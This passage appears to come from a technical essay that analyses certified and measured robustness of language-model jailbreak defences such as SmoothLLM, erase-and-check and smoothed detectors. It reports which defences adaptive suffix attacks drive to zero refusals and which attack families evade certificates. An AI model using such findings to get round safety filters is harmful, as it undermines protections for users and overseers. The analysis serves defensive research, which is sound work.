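Several jailbreak certificates do not deliver even that, because their proofs contain a number that somebody has to measure on known attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* scrambles N copies of a prompt, repairs their wording, and refuses if at least half of the responses are refusals. It criticises most other defences for offering no formal guarantee. Its own theorem guarantees refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each single copy draws a refusal with probability

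α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and a target of 95 percent, α must be at least 0.89. But α depends on the attack. If only 30 percent of a new jailbreak's scrambled copies draw a refusal, the theorem gives no guarantee, and a vote among ten copies produces a refusal only 15 percent of the time, which is worse than the 30 percent from a single copy.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* is open about where its number comes from. In its worked example, a company wants Llama-2 to withstand GCG-style attacks at least 95 percent of the time. Measurements on existing GCG suffixes give the fitted curve

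success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of altered characters. The rate drops below 5 percent at k = 6, and ten copies of each prompt are then typically enough. The curve levels off at 1.3 percent, so a company that could tolerate only 1 percent would find no suitable k. PAIR needs a larger k than GCG. The threat model also assumes an attacker who does not adapt the suffix to the altered copies, though the paper admits that attacks tuned on a substitute model are possible in theory. This brings the cycle back, because a new attack may require a new curve.

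SmoothLLM's certificate fits the same pattern. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents both SmoothLLM and PAIR, one of the two attacks that later contradicted the certificate's assumption. The defence and that attack therefore came from the same research programme.

Erase-and-check and the detector certificates of Chen and colleagues do not have this weakness, because their proofs hold for every attack in the set. Both face a practical difficulty that Mangal and colleagues themselves raise. They think certification is mainly useful when developers train the network to be easy to certify. They favour networks with a Lipschitz bound, a limit K on how fast the winning label's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 6 and K is 2, no change smaller than 3 can flip the label, and checking this takes almost no time. The standard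 attention mechanism, on which today's language models are built, has no such bound. Mangal and colleagues propose "Lipschitz transformers" only as a research direction that might lead to guarantees for language models.

Researchers who certify language models therefore mostly work with networks not trained for certification. Smoothing makes this possible, but Mangal and colleagues think it takes too much computation to check inputs while a system is running. Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies of each harmful prompt to compute its certificate. That is practical for 50 test prompts, but not for every message a chatbot receives.

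### An exact claim about a narrow set

Mangal and colleagues do not believe that anyone can specify similarity of meaning in a form that permits proof. A developer could use a second neural network to check whether two inputs mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, so a certificate that relied on the second network would be unsound. A limit on changed pixels or tokens is crude, but anyone can check whether an input stays within it. Such a limit also makes a claim easy to refute. If a developer says that replacing any two tokens in a given prompt will not change the detector's classification, one counterexample disproves the claim, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model is "robust to jailbreaks".

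Other robustness researchers agree that exactness is needed. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on distance match real threats poorly, but think that a well-defined threat model helps researchers do principled work. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) states that the threat must be formally specified to evaluate robustness meaningfully. The ICML paper on discrete-continuous smoothing also calls for guarantees over an "explicitly specified perturbation set".

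Methods for certifying a narrow set of changes can also help certify other sets. A slight rotation of an image changes many pixels, so a limit on pixel changes does not cover it, but researchers can limit the angle instead and reuse the old methods. For this reason, Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small changes the bedrock of other kinds of robustness. The ICML paper uses a similar method for text. It pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that a suffix up to the fixed length counts as replacing them and a certificate for replaced tokens applies. Role-play and persuasion have no obvious equivalent of the angle.

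However, a set can be exact without being relevant, and the most telling evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who build certificates themselves. They ask how large a radius could be before the right answer changes. They define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed for a request to lose its harmful meaning. If a request needs a harmful action and a target, K is 2. Changing two tokens can then make the request harmless, so a perfectly accurate detector is robust to one change at most. The researchers' own annotations of their 50 requests put this limit at 2.12 tokens on average.

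They then repeated each request five times within the same prompt, and the limit rose to 14.60 tokens. The repetition made the request no more dangerous and no clearer to a human reader, but an editor now had to remove the harmful meaning in five places. So a radius of two tokens may cover nearly all the edits that leave a short request harmful, but very few of those that leave a repetitive one harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that a count of changed tokens is a poor fit for the structure of meaning in language, and that future methods may need a measure closer to meaning.

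Tramèr and colleagues proved that a reliable distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. This result supports both sides, because it backs the claim that similarity of meaning is hard to formalise but also implies that any simple substitute will be wrong for some inputs.

Recent work tries to refine the specified set while keeping it exact. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* criticises the usual distances for treating all inputs and all directions of change alike. The ICML paper argues that counting replaced tokens treats every replacement as equally severe, so it also measures how far each replacement moves the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model). The proof then covers a precisely defined region, but whether nearby vectors have similar meanings is an empirical question. Jia and colleagues, for example, had to choose vectors made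 to keep antonyms apart.

Defenders of certificates can fairly say that a precise claim is easier to test and extend than a vague one. But precision does not help them choose which set of inputs to certify. Choosing that set requires evidence about what jailbreakers do.

### Gains outside the certified set

The fourth argument would matter most if it were true of language models, because it would make certification useful even against attacks that no certificate covers. Mangal and colleagues support it in a single sentence, citing work that links robustness against small changes to better performance on unfamiliar inputs, better transfer learning (reuse of a trained network for a new task), decisions that people can interpret more easily, and several other advantages. *RobustBench* has a similar list, which includes robustness to kinds of change not covered in training. The evidence comes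 mainly from vision. One item on both lists, more stable training of generative adversarial networks, concerns a technique used mostly to generate images.

They also mention that in studies of vision systems for autonomous machines, models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where the models were locally robust. This might reasonably give an operator more confidence in a certified answer. But this is a correlation on ordinary inputs, and Ghiasi and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce wrong answers with large certificates.

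The wider benefits could plausibly arise because a network that has learned to ignore meaningless details has to rely on something else, which will often be what people rely on. But this happens through training, so the argument applies poorly to erase-and-check and SmoothLLM. They leave the chatbot's weights unchanged, so they cannot have improved its internal features.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* does retrain its model, to handle prompts with many words missing. It reports that the model lost some usefulness on harmless tasks, keeping 94.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for smoothing defences that alter characters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* also observes that erase-and-check and SmoothLLM tend to refuse harmless requests.

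Experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025 offer a rough test of whether smoothing helps language models against attacks far outside any certified radius. The researchers replaced random tokens in a prompt, had another model clean up the text, and passed the result to the chatbot. This raised Vicuna's refusal rate from 4 to 94 percent against AutoDAN, an attack that searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The attacker prepared these prompts without access to the defence, so the improvement might shrink against an attacker who adapts to it.

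Smoothing made Vicuna and Llama-3 more vulnerable to the in-context attack, which puts examples of a chatbot answering harmful requests before the real request. Vicuna refused 66 percent of these prompts without smoothing, 16 percent when smoothing replaced random tokens, and 30 percent when it masked them. Llama-3's refusals fell from 86 percent to 73 percent with replacement and 69 percent with masking. Llama-2 refused every prompt with or without smoothing. A developer who added smoothing to Vicuna for its guarantee would have made the model safer against one uncertified attack but removed most of its protection against another.

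## The gap between certified and measured robustness

Certified and measured robustness usually differ widely for language models. Schwinn and colleagues call the gap significant even in older robustness research, and think that the size of language models and the complexity of natural language widen it. The gap may arise because the proof is loose, because the attack is weak, or because the two figures concern different sets of inputs, in which case the difference between them means little.

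### Loose proofs, weak attacks and mismatched sets

In a hypothetical test on 100 film reviews, the perturbation set allows two swaps from a synonym table. A method certifies 40 of the reviews, and an attack limited to the same swaps leaves 80 correctly classified. If an exhaustive check of every permitted variant found that 50 reviews stayed correctly classified under all of them, the loose proof would account for 10 reviews of the 40-review gap and the weak attack for the other 30.

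Exhaustive search is rarely possible, so researchers usually learn what causes the gap by improving either the attack or the proof. If a stronger attack lowers the measured figure from 80 reviews to 55, the old attack accounted for at least 25 reviews of the gap. Likewise, if a better proof raises the certified figure from 40 to 48, the old proof accounted for at least 8. If neither figure changes, the true value's position between them remains unknown.

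If the attacker can swap five words while the certificate still covers two, the measured figure might drop to 30, below the certified 40. This cannot happen when both figures concern the same set of edits, so a certified figure above a measured one shows that the sets differ or that one of the figures is wrong. A mismatch can also leave no sign in the figures, and readers then have to check the definitions to find it. For example, an attack that can only misspell words might leave 80 reviews correct, the same number as for synonym swaps, but the gap would not be evidence about the proof or the attack.

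### Word swaps against small classifiers

Jia and colleagues avoided the mismatch by testing their classifiers on the same family of word swaps that their proofs covered. They used IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could swap every word of a review, but in SNLI it could swap only words in the second sentence. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy when a search chose the swaps.

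| Training method | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 41% |
| Ordinary training plus altered examples | 35% | 71% |
| Training for certification | 75% | 75% |

All six figures are measured, so they are upper bounds on accuracy under the worst allowed changes. An upper bound of 8 percent is enough to show that the ordinary IMDB classifier is fragile, without any proof. The certificate makes more of a difference on SNLI, where training for certification is only four points ahead of adding altered examples. A better search might push the 71 percent measured with altered examples much lower. But the classifiers trained for certification are provably robust on a large share of test examples, and no search within the table can push their accuracy below that share.

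Interval bounds were tight enough to be useful because Jia and colleagues trained the networks for them. Training minimised a weighted sum of two quantities,

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. They started with κ at zero and with the intervals shrunk to the original words, then gradually raised κ and widened the intervals to their full size. The networks also learned to rearrange the word vectors so that each group of substitutes fitted closely into a box, which is the shape that interval bounds can describe. The looseness of a proof therefore depends on the network as well as on the method.

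Jia and colleagues based their table on an earlier word-swapping attack, in which the attacker swaps one word at a time and looks up the next substitutes using the text as altered so far. One swap can then allow or forbid another, which makes the full set of reachable texts hard to define. The certificate instead requires a list of substitutes for each word that depends only on the original text.

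TextFooler can pick words outside the synonym table used for certification, so a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler can fall below its certified accuracy even if the proof is correct. Accuracy under TextFooler may also be higher than certified accuracy, and the gap would then reflect a loose proof, a weak attack and the difference between the word changes the proof covers and those TextFooler can make.

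Measured robustness can be too low as well as too high. A changed prediction is a real failure only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Jia and colleagues took their word swaps from an earlier attack and relied on earlier findings that people thought those swaps left the label unchanged. But near-synonyms can differ in force. In one example from the recent literature, a sentence praises an airline's response to delayed flights as "thoughtful", and replacing that word with "polite" may change a language model's output. Some people would also find "polite" fainter praise. If an attack's changes alter the meaning of the text, some of its recorded successes are scoring errors.

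### A certificate for a large model's labels

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gives the airline example, applies randomized smoothing to a large language model used as a classifier. The method has four steps.

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, in which it hides random words and puts similar words in their place.
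3. It turns each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, groups the vectors into clusters and discards every copy outside the largest cluster.
4. The classifier labels the remaining copies, the most common label wins, and the vote shares determine the certified radius, with a stated confidence of 95 percent.

The tests cover SST-2 (short film reviews labelled positive or negative), AG News (news articles in four categories) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with 2,000 examples from each. Wang and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones. RanMASK hides random words and leaves the gaps open, while SelfDenoise has a language model fill the gaps. They reran both with their own shortening step, so these are not the originally published results. The last two columns show how often TextBugger, an attack that alters words and characters, flipped a label.

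| Method | Average radius, SST-2 | Average radius, AG News | Average radius, GSM8K | Attack success, SST-2 | Attack success, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 words | 2.78 words | 0.80 words | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 words | 3.08 words | 0.92 words | 44.6% | 34.4% |
| CluCERT | 1.58 words | 3.51 words | 1.16 words | 41.3% | 29.8% |

CluCERT is better in every column, but its lead over RanMASK is less than one word on every dataset. Clustering, the method's main novelty, adds 0.07 words on SST-2, 0.13 on AG News and 0.11 on GSM8K. The gain in speed may matter more in practice, since CluCERT prepares the copies in about a seventh of the time that SelfDenoise needs. On SST-2 the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so many reviews have a radius well below 1.58.

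If the success rate counts only reviews that the model first classified correctly, as is usual, Vicuna still classified about 53 percent of all SST-2 reviews correctly after the TextBugger attack. This figure is hard to compare with the radius of 1.58 because the radii are for ChatGPT-3.5, a model available only through OpenAI's interface. The results also do not include the number of words TextBugger changed.

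The shortening step causes a further mismatch, because the certified radius applies to word changes in the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word in the full text may lead the language model to rank the other words differently and keep a different selection, so a single edit can become several in the shortened text. A certified radius of 2 therefore doesn't mean that the system withstands any two changes to what a user types.

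A more basic doubt about the proof is whether the certified figure is a lower bound at all. Suppose the shortened text has ten words, each copy keeps two of them, and 85 percent of the original's copies get the right label. If an attacker changes two words, 17 of the 45 possible copies, or 38 percent, contain at least one changed word. In the worst case, all of these copies were labeled correctly before the attack and are labeled incorrectly after it. That leaves only 47 percent with the right label, less than a majority, so a cautious proof certifies only one change.

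Wang and colleagues multiply the 38 percent loss by a stability factor, which they approximate by the vote share, here 0.85. This reduces the loss to 32 percent, which leaves 53 percent of the votes and raises the radius from 1 to 2. They state that this step assumes copies showing the changed words are right about as often as other copies. But an attacker would try to change the words that most affect the label, such as "superb" in a film review, and copies that show "superb" are probably right more often than copies that hide it. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the words an attacker would choose.

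The proof also requires the copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. Leaving the gaps blank ensures this, but CluCERT fills them with similar words, drawn largely from WordNet, a database of synonyms. If "superb" is changed to "awful" and the method hides that word, it may fill the gap with "excellent" in the original and "terrible" in the altered text, so the copies differ even though neither changed word is visible. The formal definition rules this out by making the replacement depend only on the text around the gap, but that doesn't seem to describe a search for synonyms of the hidden word. The radii in the table are therefore better understood as estimates than as guarantees.

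For GSM8K, a larger certified radius isn't always better. The formal guarantee covers any word replacement, and replacing "three" with "five" in a math problem usually changes the correct answer. A model that kept its original answer after such a change would be certified as robust but give the wrong answer, as in the examples of Tramèr and colleagues.

### What a strong attack did to chatbots

For generative models, the measured figures come from Chen and colleagues, who tested seven defences on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-3. They added 20-token suffixes to 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Four of the defences are deterministic, so they always treat the same prompt the same way: a filter for improbable text, examples of refusals placed in the prompt, the self-reminder, and an optimised safety prompt. The other three alter the prompt at random. Two replace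 or mask tokens and use another model to clean up the result, and the third is SmoothLLM.

The table shows the range of refusal rates across the three models. In the middle column, the attacker prepared the suffix against the undefended model. In the last column, the attacker knew the defence and optimised the suffix against the whole system.

| Defence | Refused, attacker without knowledge of the defence | Refused, attacker with full knowledge |
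|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 70–100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals | 94–100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86–100% | 0% |
| Optimised safety prompt | 86–100% | 0–2% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 92–100% | 82–86% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86–100% | 80–88% |
| SmoothLLM | not reported | 62–68% |

For the deterministic defences, there is hardly any gap. True robustness cannot be below zero, and the attack lowers the upper bound to zero or nearly zero. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample, since 0 refusals out of 50 are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6 percent. A certificate for 20-token suffixes could add almost nothing, because these systems have almost no robustness to certify. Chen and colleagues caution that the defences may still be useful in practice, because most attackers know less about a system than the attacker in their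 study did.

The figures of 62 to 88 percent for the randomised defences are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call them loose upper bounds because the attack did not reliably converge against random alterations, even in 1,000 steps. Another sign of this is that Vicuna with random masking refused 86 percent of requests whether or not the attacker knew the defence. Knowing the defence can only help an attacker, who is free to ignore it, and against the deterministic defences it reduced refusals to almost nothing. Since it made no difference against random masking, the search probably failed to use it.

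For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to which randomised defence is best. Random masking scores higher than SmoothLLM on every model, but Chen and colleagues decline to conclude that it is more robust. They think a more plausible explanation is that masking adds more randomness, which disrupts the search more.

Another of their arguments is weaker than it seems. They point out that a suffix can make a request harmless, and infer that true robustness must be far below the measured 80 percent or more. For example, their masked detector labels a question about making a bomb "safe" once the words "do not answer this question" follow it. But the measured figure is the share of chatbot replies that are refusals. A chatbot told not to answer will probably refuse, which the test counts as a success for the defence. The example therefore doesn't show that a suffix can get a harmful answer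 out of the defended chatbot.

The evidence that the attack is weak is good but indirect. Nobody in this study broke the randomised defences with a 20-token suffix, and given these results, the true robustness could be anywhere from zero to the measured figure. The results also apply only to suffixes, so the success of the in-context attack against smoothed Vicuna does not show that the measured figures are too high.

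Schwinn and colleagues describe weak attacks as a general problem for language models. In image research, an attacker with full knowledge of an undefended model could usually break it completely, whatever its size. They wrote in 2025 that automatic attacks on chatbots typically succeed considerably less than 100 percent of the time, even without a defence, and that human jailbreakers still do better. Their claim about undefended models no longer holds for the three small models tested by Chen and colleagues, none of which refused any request. It remains plausible that attacks on randomised defences are weak.

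Image researchers also had a simple check on their evaluations. They removed every limit on the attacker, who could then replace the whole picture. If accuracy did not fall to zero, the test was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check does not work for chatbots, because automatic attacks without any limit may still fail unless a person puts in considerable work. An evaluator who measures 82 percent therefore has no easy way to tell whether the defence is strong or the test is weak.

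### Why the certified radii are so small

Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which they made by instructing a chat model to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The smoothed detector classifies many copies of a prompt, each with some tokens randomly replaced or masked and then cleaned up by another model. It labels the prompt harmful if the share of "unsafe" copies reaches a threshold. When the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the request, the average certified radius with random replacement is 1.02 tokens for Vicuna, 1.86 for Llama-2, 1.54 for Llama-3 and 2.02 for OpenAI's larger GPT-4o. With masking, the averages range from 1.00 to 2.00.

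A radius of 2 covers about 170 billion variants of a 12-token request, because the attacker may replace any two tokens with any others from a vocabulary of 50,257. The synonym table of Jia and colleagues lets an attacker change every word at once but offers only a few substitutes for each. Neither set of variants contains the other, so one cannot rank the two certificates by the number of changes they allow.

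Radii for arbitrary tokens are small because the copies of two different prompts overlap little. With masking, a copy could have come from either prompt only if every token in which they differ is masked. If each token is masked with a probability of 10 percent, all the changed tokens are hidden in 10 percent of the copies when there is one, 1 percent when there are two and 0.1 percent when there are three. The other copies each show at least one changed token, and the proof must cover the worst case, in which the detector gets all of them wrong. Adding noise to images causes less of this problem, because a slightly altered picture still produces largely the same noisy copies.

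A majority vote would therefore certify nothing here. Chen and colleagues obtain positive radii by setting the threshold at 0.0046 percent, or about one copy in 22,000. With masking, the average radius for three of the detectors is 1.64 at this threshold. It falls to 0.89 at a threshold of 1 percent and to zero at 10 percent.

Chen and colleagues show that the proof gives the largest guarantee possible from the detector's vote share on the original prompt alone, because some conceivable detector with the same vote share would fail just outside that guarantee. The proof is probably loose for the real detector, which is likely much more robust than the worst conceivable one. It counts only how many tokens change, so replacing "the" is treated as being as dangerous as replacing "bomb". Proving a larger guarantee would require more information about the detector.

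Chen and colleagues obtained larger radii in a separate test, meant to resemble an adversarial suffix. The procedure keeps the first ten tokens of the request fixed and adds 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end. It then randomly alters each token after the tenth, this time with a probability of 25 percent. For the Llama-3 detector, the average radius is 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. SmoothLLM reaches 5.26, but measured in characters. The radius counts replaced tokens inside the padded region after the tenth token, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is not the length of a suffix that an attacker may add.

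The overlap between masked copies largely determined this result, because it limits the radius that any detector can reach. At a masking rate of 25 percent, the procedure hides seven changed tokens together in 0.0061 percent of the copies, which is above the threshold of 0.0046 percent. It hides eight in only 0.0015 percent, which is below it. Even a perfect detector could therefore not get a radius above 7, and the actual average was 6.57. The same calculation gives a maximum of 4 at a masking rate of 10 percent, where the measured average was 3.87, and a maximum of 14 at a rate of 50 percent, where the average was 12.35.

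The detector comes so close to the maximum probably because AdvBench requests are short, and the ten fixed tokens often contain most of the harmful request. The figure of 6.57 therefore depends more on the chosen masking rate and threshold than on Llama-3. When the attacker may change any token, the calculated maximum is 4, and the best detector averages about half of that. In this setting, the procedure sometimes masks the words that make the request harmful, and the detector misses it.

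An attack that changes 20 tokens is far outside these radii. At a masking rate of 25 percent, the procedure would hide all 20 changed tokens in roughly one copy in a trillion. To certify 20 replacements at the same threshold, it would have to mask at least 61 percent of the region. Chen and colleagues tested masking rates of 50 percent and 100 percent. At 100 percent the radius is unlimited, because the detector receives only the ten tokens that the attacker cannot change.

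The radius also depends on which model cleans up the copies. Chen and colleagues normally used a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted text. When they used GPT-4o instead, the suffix radius with random replacement fell from 6.41 to 1.28, because GPT-4o changed too many words and often made harmful requests harmless. With Vicuna or Llama-3, every radius was zero because these models mostly failed to follow the instructions.

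Finally, the guarantees are statistical. Each radius holds with 99 percent confidence for its own prompt, but Chen and colleagues do not correct for testing 50 prompts. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one radius is too large could be as high as about 40 percent. More copies per prompt would tighten the estimates, but going from 100,000 to a million did not change the average radius, and the full set of certificates already took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors.

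### Whether the two sets of figures can be compared

Randomised defences withstand 80 percent of 20-token attacks, while certificates cover only two to six tokens. Chen and colleagues state in an appendix that these figures are not directly comparable. They differ in more than the number of tokens.

| | Attack tests | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | The chatbot's reply | The detector's label for the prompt |
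| Who decides | A list of refusal phrases | The share of copies labelled "unsafe" |
| What the attacker may do | Append 20 tokens | Replace a limited number of tokens |
| Altered copies per prompt, with token replacement or masking | One | One million |
| Result | Share of requests refused | Average number of replaced tokens |
| Models | Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama-3 | The same three and GPT-4o |

The certificates give a lower bound on the detector's robustness, but the attack tests measured only the chatbot's replies, so none of the attack results gives a matching upper bound. A chatbot may refuse a request that a detector would have passed, or answer one that it would have stopped. In a system with both, a harmful answer occurs only if the detector misses the prompt and the chatbot complies.

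The list of refusal phrases also introduces errors, because the test counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of ten fixed phrases. Harmless nonsense can therefore count as a successful attack, which makes measured robustness too low. Measured robustness is too high when a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions is counted as a refusal. The figure is therefore not strictly an upper bound, even for the chatbot. Using a language model as the judge may not solve this. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

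An average radius is also hard to compare with a success rate. The average is 2 if every request has a radius of 2, but also if half the requests have a radius of 4 and half have a radius of 0. Against an attacker who replaces two tokens, 100 percent of requests are certified in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Certified accuracy at a stated radius would be more informative because it is a share of requests, which can be compared with the success rate of an attack limited to the same number of replacements.

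A proper comparison would take one smoothed detector, with its threshold and number of copies fixed, and let an attacker replace two tokens in each of the 50 requests. The share of requests certified at radius 2 would be a lower bound on the detector's true robustness, and the share still labelled harmful after the attack would be an upper bound. If the two were far apart, a better attack could show how much of the gap was due to the first attack missing replacements that work. The attack would take a lot of computation if each attempt required close to a million copies, and an attacker who used fewer would again be weaker than the threat model allows.

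Erase-and-check comes closer to this ideal for prompts with an added suffix. For suffixes within its length limit, the method's certified accuracy is essentially the filter's accuracy on the original requests, and no such suffix can reduce the measured accuracy below that level.

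## How many jailbreaks a limit on edits can cover

Certified radii are about two tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that for short requests, no method of proof could enlarge them more than slightly, because a larger radius would include texts that are no longer harmful.

### The ceiling set by meaning

Take the request "Tell me how to ACTION the TARGET", where the words in capitals stand for a harmful verb and a dangerous object of one token each. Suppose that either word alone still gives the intention away. An editor then has to replace both to make the request harmless, for instance by turning it into "Tell me how to paint the fence". K, the smallest number of tokens whose information has to go, is therefore 2. A detector that classifies both texts correctly must change its label somewhere within two replacements, so its label can stay constant for one replacement at most. In general, if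 R is the largest number of replacements over which the right label remains "harmful", then

R ≤ K − 1.

Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound. The true R can be lower, because a replacement can add meaning as well as remove it. For example, replacing "make" with "detect" turns "How do I make a bomb?" into an innocent question, so R is zero for that request. Chen and colleagues also seem to set K too high in their K = 2 case. They say that the request needs both an action and a target to be harmful, but then removing either one would make it harmless, and K would be 1.

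K − 1 averages 2.12 tokens in Chen and colleagues' annotations, and the GPT-4o detector with random replacement has an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. For character-level smoothing, the figures are 4.04 and 3.84 characters. If the annotations are right, even a perfect proof could raise the average token radius by only about 0.1 unless the detector misclassified some texts.

The annotations are weak evidence because nobody outside the team repeated them, and people may disagree about which words make a request harmful. Some individual requests may also have a certified radius above their own limit, which the averages would not show. But for the reasons given above, the most likely error is that the annotated limit is too high. If the limit is lower, better proofs could increase the certified radius even less.

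The Human Bound applies only to detectors that agree with human judgement, which a real detector may not do. In one test, Chen and colleagues masked random tokens and had GPT-4o fill the gaps before the Llama-3 detector classified the text. The average radius was 2.76 tokens, above the annotated 2.12. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the context even after someone has changed the words that made it harmful. The detector then labels some texts harmful that a person would call harmless, and the certificate covers those wrong labels too.

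Whether this matters depends on how much harm false alarms do. A detector certified for one replacement around the question about making a bomb must also block the question about detecting one, which a security guard might ask. But most texts within two replacements of a harmful request are nonsense that nobody would send, so blocking them does no harm. A developer could reasonably accept a radius above the Human Bound if few sensible questions fall inside it. Chen and colleagues set their detector's threshold by testing it on ordinary prompts from MTBench, a collection of everyday tasks. That test gives little evidence of how often the detector would block harmless questions that closely resemble harmful ones.

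### The ceiling set by the noise

Smoothing adds another limit, because random masking sometimes hides every token that made the request harmful, and even a perfect detector would not flag such a copy. If each token is masked with probability β, all K of these tokens are hidden in a fraction β^K of the copies, so at most 1 − β^K of the votes can be "harmful". Chen and colleagues use the term "Bayesian Bound" for the largest radius that such a vote could support.

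With K = 2 and a masking rate of 10 percent, the detector can get at most 99 percent of the votes. In the worst case the proof must cover, changing one token lowers this share by 90 points to 9 percent, far above the threshold of 0.0046 percent, while changing two lowers it by 99 points to zero. The largest possible radius is therefore 1, the same as the Human Bound.

The two ceilings diverge for longer prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote each request two, three or five times in one prompt and certified the Llama-3 detector on the result. They multiplied K by the number of copies instead of annotating the longer prompts again. The figures below are averages in tokens, for random replacement at a rate of 25 percent.

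| Times the request appears | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

The gap between the Human Bound and the Bayesian Bound grows from 0.02 to 6.64 tokens, while the certified radius stays 0.82 to 1.34 tokens below the Bayesian Bound. When the request appears five times, the certified radius is about eight tokens below the Human Bound. Only 1.34 of those tokens arise because the detector misses harmful copies that an ideal detector would catch. The other 6.64 come from the smoothing method, which alters all tokens at the same rate and bases its proof on the vote share alone.

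A higher masking rate helps only with longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues raised the rate from 10 to 25 percent, the average radius for single requests fell from 1.82 to 1.44 tokens, because the procedure hid the harmful words more often. For requests repeated five times, it rose from 3.88 to 6.84. A developer who must choose one rate for all prompts will get a smaller radius on some of them than another rate would give.

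Better methods could therefore enlarge the certificates for long prompts. They might use noise that leaves the important words unchanged, or a proof that uses more information about the detector. The possible gain on real prompts is unknown, since few people write the same request five times, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the result carries over to natural long texts. Even reaching the Human Bound in this test would mean a radius of 14 or 15 replaced tokens in a prompt of several dozen, which would be useful only against attackers who replace a few tokens and leave the others in place.

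### What one inserted word does

Suppose a certificate covers any two token replacements in a 12-token request. Strictly, it covers no insertions, because inserting even one token makes the request longer and the proof applies only to texts of the original length.

Adding a dummy token at the end of the request solves the problem of length, but an inserted token still shifts everything after it. A token inserted at the very end changes one position, one inserted just before the last word changes two, and one inserted at the front changes all 13. A radius of 2 therefore normally covers only the last two of the 13 places where an attacker could insert a token. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a single inserted word voids certificates based on substitution.

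Their own certificate uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. An inserted word therefore counts as one edit wherever it appears. They smooth the classifier by deleting words at random, a method introduced in *RS-Del* (2023) and previously applied only to malware detection. If this deletes the inserted word, the remaining words could equally have come from the original text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues explain in *AdaptDel* (2025) that random deletion alone can support a certificate against all three kinds of edit, because it reduces texts of different lengths to the same shorter text.

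The certified radius in CERT-ED is

r = log(1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2) / log(p_del), rounded down,

where p₁ and p₂ are again the estimated vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and p_del is the probability of deleting each word. If the procedure deletes 90 percent of the words and the vote is unanimous, the formula gives log 0.5 / log 0.9, or 6.6, so the largest possible radius is six edits.

The median radius was six edits for a set of emails averaging 228 words, eight for news articles averaging 385 words, and two for film reviews, where a single "not" can reverse the verdict. With smoothing, the spam filter classified about 97.8 percent of the emails correctly, compared with 98.0 percent without it.

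These results depend on long texts, in which a classifier can recognise spam from a tenth of the words. Deleting 90 percent of a 12-token harmful request would leave about one token on average, and the detector would usually have nothing to recognise. A lower deletion rate would keep more of the request but reduce the largest possible radius, to three edits at 80 percent.

AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text and reports an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts covered by a certificate. In the results of *CERT-ED*, each additional edit accounts for roughly six or seven orders of magnitude, so an increase of 30 would correspond to only four or five more edits.

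Certificates based on edit distance remove an arbitrary weakness of the older ones, because an attacker can no longer escape the guarantee just by adding a word such as "please". But the certified radii are still small compared with the amount of text many jailbreaks add or rewrite.

### What jailbreaks leave of the original request

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, classifies 34 attacks by whether they work on individual tokens or on the prompt as a whole. Eight work only on tokens, 23 only on the whole prompt, and three on both. A limit on token edits therefore doesn't naturally describe most published attacks.

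The table compares the main jailbreak families with two certificates. The first covers replacing any two tokens of the original request. The second is an erasure certificate, such as that of erase-and-check, and covers up to 20 tokens added at the end. The numbers of changed tokens are rough estimates based on how each family works, not measurements.

| Family | Does the original request survive? | Tokens changed | Covered by two replacements? | Covered by erasure? |
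|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Yes | About 20 added | No | Yes, up to the length limit |
| Random spelling changes | Readable, but with different tokens | Often most of the request | Only if very few tokens change | No |
| Obfuscation, such as ciphers | No | Nearly all | No | No |
| Role-play | Usually | Dozens or hundreds added | No | Rarely, as most added text comes first |
| Persuasion | Often reworded | Many replaced and added | No | No |
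| Translation | Only in meaning | Nearly all | No | No |
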